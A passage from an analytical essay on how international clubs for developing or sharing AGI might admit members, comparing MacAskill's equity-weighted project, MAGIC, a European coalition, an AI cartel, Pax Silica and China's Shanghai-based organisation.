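| Revenue | It can buy weapons or chips | Only by stopping future payments |
| Restricted access to a model | Its economy and research speed up | Yes, at once |
| Computing power | It can run AI models and perhaps train its own | Yes if rented, no if sold |
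| Model weights | It can run, alter and copy the AI as it likes | No |
| A vote or veto | It can limit what the club does with AGI | Only by breaking the agreement |

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and whoever has them has the model. With restricted access, a state instead sends requests to a model on the club's computers and never holds a copy of the weights. The club can refuse dangerous requests, slow the model down or cut the state off. It can also offer an older model, or one that does a single job such as diagnosing disease.

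These choices can change whom a founder is willing to admit. Take the founder with an r of 0.5 that gave its chief rival 60% of the weight. Full membership would bring the rival a gain of 10, which the founder counted as a loss of 3, more than the 0.5 the rival would contribute. Now suppose the founder minds only the part of the rival's gain that could become power. If the club gave the rival medicines worth 10, and a tenth of that value could become power, the founder would lose only 0.3 and would admit the rival if it still contributed 0.5.

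The rival might still refuse. It would want the medicines, but if the club asked it to give up its own AGI programme in return, it would weigh them against everything that programme might bring. A state with no prospect of building AGI would have much less to give up.

### How benefits become power

Money is the easiest benefit to convert into military power. Suppose a state has an income of 100, spends 3 of it on its armed forces, and receives 5 a year from the club. If it spends the payment the same way as the rest of its income, its military budget rises to 3.15. If it spends the whole payment on weapons, the budget rises to 8. The club could insist that the money go to hospitals, but a state that was already spending 5 on hospitals could pay for them with the club's money and spend its own 5 on the army.

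Access to AI becomes power more slowly. Suppose two economies start at the same size and would not grow without AI. The leader's best model makes its economy grow by 4% a year, and the leader lets the other state use an older model that brings 2% growth. The leader's economy is 21% larger after ten years and 47% larger after twenty. Both states are richer and the leader is still pulling ahead, but even this cautious form of sharing reduces its lead. If it had shared nothing, its economy would have been 48% larger after ten years and more than twice as large after twenty.

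Restricted access can also add to the leader's power. A country whose hospitals and tax offices run on a foreign model has to be cautious about quarrelling with the government that can switch it off. Clare and colleagues list this dependence among the drawbacks of benefit sharing, but note that a leading state may see it as an advantage. Some governments want to share in AI mainly to develop their own and influence the technology's direction. They would rather have chips and training for their engineers than access to someone else's model, but chips and training are among the things a leader is most reluctant to share.

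Defensive technology looks safer to share. AI that finds flaws in software or detects a new epidemic early helps the recipient without obviously threatening anyone. Missile defence is riskier to share, because a state that can block retaliation has less to fear from starting a war.

Benefit sharing is also limited as a reason to join because much of what a club could safely share may reach outsiders anyway. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source AI models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling fast. A state that can buy access to a good model on the open market won't make large concessions for the club's permission to use one. If the club wants a serious competitor to stop developing AGI, it will probably have to offer some power as well.

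### MacAskill's nine founders

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill designs a club that offers some states more than others. The paper was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, which he notes is a much higher bar than some people have in mind. His model for the club is Intelsat, the international organisation that ran early communications satellites, in which countries invested and voted in proportion to their stakes.

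The project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips.

| Grade | Share of equity | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Profits, most votes, half the project's computing power on its soil |
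| Eight other founders | 15% between them | Profits, votes, part of the encrypted model, access to the off switches |
| Later members | Up to 23% between them | Profits, votes for states, the right to buy advanced chips |
| States in good standing | 10% between them | Profits, access to some models, trade in AI products, a promise to respect their sovereignty |
| All other states | None | No AI-related trade |

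A state is in good standing if it doesn't attack the project's members or train frontier models without the project's permission. It doesn't have to join. Companies can buy shares too, but they get no votes.

Under MacAskill's rules, votes follow equity, and later members can buy only from the 23% set aside for them. The United States would therefore keep its 52% however many members joined. A newcomer would reduce only the influence of other newcomers, which removes one of the main reasons for incumbents to refuse applicants. If each state had one vote instead, a founder's share would fall from 11% with nine members to 2% with 50.

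Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. These decisions include the AI's basic values, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. The United States could block any major decision, but so could any four of the other founders.

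Later members would have much less influence. The nine founders together hold 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds. If they stayed united, they could pass anything, even if China had bought all of the remaining 23%.

The project would also be hard to close to new members. The draft treaty that Forethought published with the proposal treats excluding an applicant that is willing to invest and follow the rules as a major decision, which requires a large majority. Under the main proposal, four founders could block an exclusion that the other five wanted. In the exclusive clubs of earlier sections, by contrast, an applicant needed the incumbents' consent to join.

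The draft treaty leaves out the founders' separate agreement, though, which may matter if unsold shares carry no votes. At the start, the United States would hold 52 of the founders' 67 points, or 78% of the votes, and could take major decisions by itself. If states in good standing could vote their 10%, it would still have 67.5%. Selling shares to companies wouldn't reduce its share of the votes, because companies can't vote. On this reading, the other founders would have no formal check on the United States until other states had bought enough shares.

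The payments to states in good standing would barely change anyone's rank. Half of the reserved 10% is split equally among them and half in proportion to population. Suppose the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and all of the roughly 190 countries qualified. A country of 100 million people would receive about $0.9 billion, and the United States would receive $520 billion from its own shares. A later member could become much stronger, because a 5% stake would bring it $50 billion a year, more than most governments spend on their armed forces.

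The leader's strongest protection is a ban on competition. Members agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approves and can check that the model won't automate AI research. A small country gives up almost nothing by agreeing, but China would give up its best chance of overtaking the United States in return for a minority stake in a project that the United States mostly controls. MacAskill wants China to join and keeps Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier, but he assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder. A Chinese government that cared about rank would find these terms attractive only if it were pessimistic about its own programme or very worried about the dangers of a race.

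### Would the United States keep to the terms?

The other founders would give money, talent and chip-making machines to a project dominated by one state, so the proposal gives them several ways to restrain it. Half the computing power would be outside the United States. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights so that no founder could decrypt them alone.

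MacAskill suggests handling the encryption with secret sharing, which splits a key among several holders. If two holders were enough to recover the key, it could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder would know one point on the line. A holder can't learn anything about the height from one point, because lines at every angle pass through it, but two points determine the line. With a more complicated curve, the project could require six points, so that six of the nine founders had to cooperate. The United States would then need five partners to unlock the model.

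Both safeguards have weaknesses. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so once the founders had agreed to run the model in an American data centre, they would depend on its hardware and staff to prevent anyone from making a copy. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the proposal, that the United States might well refuse the switches. He offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the other eight founders owned half the chips and destroyed them, the United States might be able to continue alone with the other half.

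The timing also favours the United States. Before AGI exists, the United States needs its partners' chips, machines and researchers, and those partners could supply China or start a rival project. Afterwards it may need none of them. Members have to replace the interim treaty within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This avoids locking in decisions that people may regret, but it could also mean that the other founders have to renegotiate their protections when they have least to bargain with. This is the commitment problem behind Fearon's first condition, in which a state can't credibly promise not to use a relative gain to demand more later.

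The United States would have reasons to keep its word. Its partners would help pay, and MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. If the holders of the other 90% of the equity paid all the costs in proportion to their shares, the United States would pay 58% and keep a majority of the votes. It would also get a secure supply of chips, and it might recruit foreign researchers who would be nervous about helping the United States build AGI on its own.

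MacAskill adds that because the terms require so little of the United States, its partners' threats might not need to be very credible to persuade it to accept the terms. That is probably right, but the terms that require least of the United States also protect its partners least. It would lose little by letting them vote on ordinary decisions if it can win those votes anyway. A switch that could turn off its most powerful technology would be a real restraint, but MacAskill expects the United States to reject that term.

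Weak restraints could still be useful. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that even a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing somewhat if Chinese leaders expected America's allies to be a moderating influence. For that to work, Beijing would have to believe the allies could influence decisions about weapons and threats, where the stakes would be highest.

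MacAskill himself has become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that any intelligence explosion would be relatively muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make AI safe. If he is right, a lead in AI would be less dangerous, and the case for a joint project would be weaker. Membership would also threaten incumbents less, so states may find it easiest to share AGI when they least need a club to do it.

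### A single laboratory for everyone

An older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), tries to avoid the problem by letting no state own AGI. One highly secure laboratory would have a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs above a limit anywhere else and deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft.

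Any country could join MAGIC, and members would share the benefits equitably. The first benefits would probably be scientific results, such as new medicines, which cost little or nothing to pass on to one more member. Only carefully selected experts would take part in the most advanced research, and the laboratory would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

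In the three-state example, each state held a third of all power before AGI. If a neutral laboratory held the AGI and gave all three the same medicines, each would still hold a third, and no state would lose rank by admitting another member. But a state that expected to be the sole owner was hoping for half of all power, so MAGIC would mean giving up that lead, whoever else joined. The proposal leaves political feasibility aside, though it suggests that the United States and a few other countries could begin with their own bans.

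The laboratory's directors would control a technology that no government had, and states might compete for influence over them instead of competing to build AGI. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which is on good terms with both the United States and China. This would make it harder for either country to seize the laboratory, but it could also leave a small state responsible for defending an extremely valuable site.

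### An open coalition that can switch AI off

Another approach starts with states that have no lead in AI to protect. France, Britain and other European countries could form a coalition open to any state, gather their computing power at a few closely monitored sites, and invite the United States and China to do the same. Some supporters would let a minority of members, perhaps 30%, shut down a site they considered dangerous.

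Such a coalition has good reasons to stay open. Its members are behind the two leaders, so a newcomer barely lowers their rank, and each one brings money, chips or part of the supply chain that gives the coalition more bargaining power with those leaders. Sharing the right to shut down a site also becomes safer as the coalition grows. Three members could use it in a coalition of ten, but it would take 15 in a coalition of 50, so no small group of troublemakers could stop the work.

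The leaders have much less reason to join. Supporters suggest giving more weight to population and need when allocating computing power. Allocating it by population alone would give the United States about 4%, whereas MacAskill's project would put half the computing power on its territory. Europeans would therefore have to threaten consequences for refusing. They could warn that if a state developed AGI outside a common framework, they might respond with trade restrictions, then cyberattacks or sabotage, and as a last resort missile strikes on data centres. French and British nuclear weapons would be meant to deter the target from retaliating.

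These threats are the weakest part of the plan. The American or Chinese government might doubt that France would attack the data centres of a far stronger nuclear power, and announcing the threats could damage the alliances that Europe relies on. If the threats were believable, they could make a war more likely. The coalition also might not stay open if it pulled ahead, because its members would be tempted, like any other incumbent, to protect their lead by refusing new members.

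### An AI cartel

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a narrower form of cooperation, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on rules for military AI. Members wouldn't build AGI together or give each other their models.

The cartel is meant to solve an arms control problem. The same AI can plan deliveries or coordinate a swarm of drones, so inspectors would have to examine the systems themselves, and could learn military and commercial secrets. By contrast, they can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's army. Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware, or require them to explain their decisions in ways that civilian systems need not.

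Rivals could join this club without losing rank to each other. If China followed the same labelling rules as the United States, it would gain no American technology, and each country could see more clearly what the other was building. Vaynman and Volpe assume, however, that no major power will get far ahead for long. A state that expected a decisive lead might prefer to keep its military systems hard to recognise.

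Vaynman and Volpe want the cartel to be small because cartels work best when the members are producers with similar interests and capabilities. Members would impose stricter rules on everyone else than on themselves. Other countries would have to adopt the cartel's standards to receive military AI or security guarantees, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires safeguards from countries that buy civilian nuclear technology. They also note that states with important military technologies often create exclusive clubs to protect their advantages. A cartel could therefore stay small both because a few members find it easier to agree and because they want to stay ahead of everyone else, and we couldn't tell from its size alone which reason mattered more.

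### Pax Silica

The United States and China each already lead a large group of governments on AI. Neither group is building AGI jointly, but both show that a leading state will accept many partners when it gives them relatively little.

The United States announced Pax Silica in 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs that AI depends on. According to Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security*, the United Arab Emirates was the ninth country to sign, after the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and Britain. India was due to follow a month later. By June 2026, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 21 members, including the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and Argentina. The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries,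 Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026) gave the number as 24. In the same week, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on the opportunities of AI, but signing it didn't make them members of Pax Silica.

Members get help with trade and investment. The National describes Pax Pass, a planned scheme that would speed up shipments of important AI goods through Panama by approving trusted shippers in advance. The United States and the United Arab Emirates are also exploring cooperation on data centres, energy and manufacturing. These could become important sources of power in time, especially for a country that hosts a lot of computing, but they fall far short of handing over model weights.

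On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed to protect technologies that would give a hostile state "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage", along with the ports, networks and power supplies that AI supply chains need. They also proposed five working groups on subjects including supply chains, security, and the use of AI in important industries. The declaration uses the term "super intelligence", but according to a footnote, for some participants this just means artificial intelligence. The declaration contains no rules for admitting members and no promise to share models or chips.

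The ten signatories were the nine earliest members and India. This might be the start of an inner circle, in which a few states cooperate on sensitive technology and a larger group trades with them. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* calls Israel a founding member and says a central aim is to keep sensitive knowledge from leaking. But it is unclear why the other members didn't sign. The United States may not have invited them, or they may have needed more time or disliked the text. If several of them had asked to sign and been turned away, that would be much better evidence of a self-limiting club.

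### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's grouping began with more members. *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), a notice from the Shanghai city government, reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The organisation will be based in Shanghai and aims to promote cooperation on AI, improve its governance and spread its benefits to all humanity. The notice mentions "joint contribution, and shared benefits", but gives no details of what members will contribute or receive, how they will vote, or how other countries can join.

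Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, writes that China first proposed the organisation in July 2025, and names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan among the signatories. Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds that the founders come from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, and include Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries. Since all 29 countries signed on the same day, the number shows how many partners China could assemble at the start, but not how existing members will treat later applicants.

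Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings. If membership of either gave a state real power, the two leaders would have strong reasons to object, because Kazakhstan could pass technology or secrets from one bloc to the other. The overlap suggests that they don't yet see ordinary membership as a serious risk, though one country is weak evidence.

### Did they grow because they share little power?

The models would predict this kind of growth. When membership brings almost no power, a new member barely lowers the others' rank, so a port or a copper mine is reason enough to admit it. Each grouping also lacks the other's leader, which resembles the case where the founder admitted eight states and excluded only its chief rival. But nothing indicates that China has applied to Pax Silica, or that the United States has applied to the organisation in Shanghai, so they may not have been excluded.

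There are other explanations for the growth. Both leaders want customers and supporters for their rules, so they benefit from having more members even if a member contributes little else. Joining also requires very little of a country, so both agreements may be large because they are what Nordhaus calls shallow. And in the United States, private companies own the leading models, so the government may have had little AI of its own to share, even if it wanted to.

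So far the groupings show that states will form large clubs for things like supply chains and standards, but not whether the same states would share AGI. We could learn more if one of the leaders offered its partners something closer to power, for example if the United States gave some members of Pax Silica access to a model that it withheld from everyone else. If it then turned away others that were willing to join and had something useful to contribute, concern about rank would be a plausible reason. If it kept extending access, that would count against the idea that such clubs limit themselves.

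### Safety and secrecy

A club might also limit access because AGI is dangerous. Clare and colleagues warn that wider access to powerful AI could help people carry out surveillance or develop biological weapons, and make competition less safe. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that open membership may conflict with security, so they would admit most countries to the ban but few people to the research.

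The risk of theft rises with the number of copies. If every member held the weights and had an independent 2% chance of having them stolen in any year, a club of nine would have a 17% chance of at least one theft that year, and a club of 30 would have a 45% chance. But if one site held the only copy and the other members used the model remotely, the risk could stay near 2% however many states joined, as long as remote users couldn't extract the model. The risk of theft is therefore a stronger reason to limit the number of copies than to limit the number of members.

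A lead can also serve safety directly. One of MacAskill's main reasons for wanting a monopoly is that the leader could slow down at a dangerous moment without being overtaken. A project 12 months ahead can pause for most of a year. If sharing its technology cuts the lead to three months, it can pause for at most three, unless the recipients agree to pause too. A club with this aim has reason to keep its methods from any state that might race, but also to admit that state if it will accept the same limits and let others check that it complies. A club that cared only about rank would want to keep the state behind even then.

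An incumbent that wanted to protect its rank could easily say it was worried about safety, and might even believe it. The United States cited secrecy as a reason for withholding atomic information from Britain, and its motives are still hard to separate. Outsiders could look at how the club treats an applicant whose security has improved. If leaks were the only concern, better security should eventually get the applicant in. They could also look at whether the club shares benefits that pose little danger. Fear of theft or misuse might explain a refusal to share model weights, but it wouldn't explain a refusal to share revenue or tested medicines.
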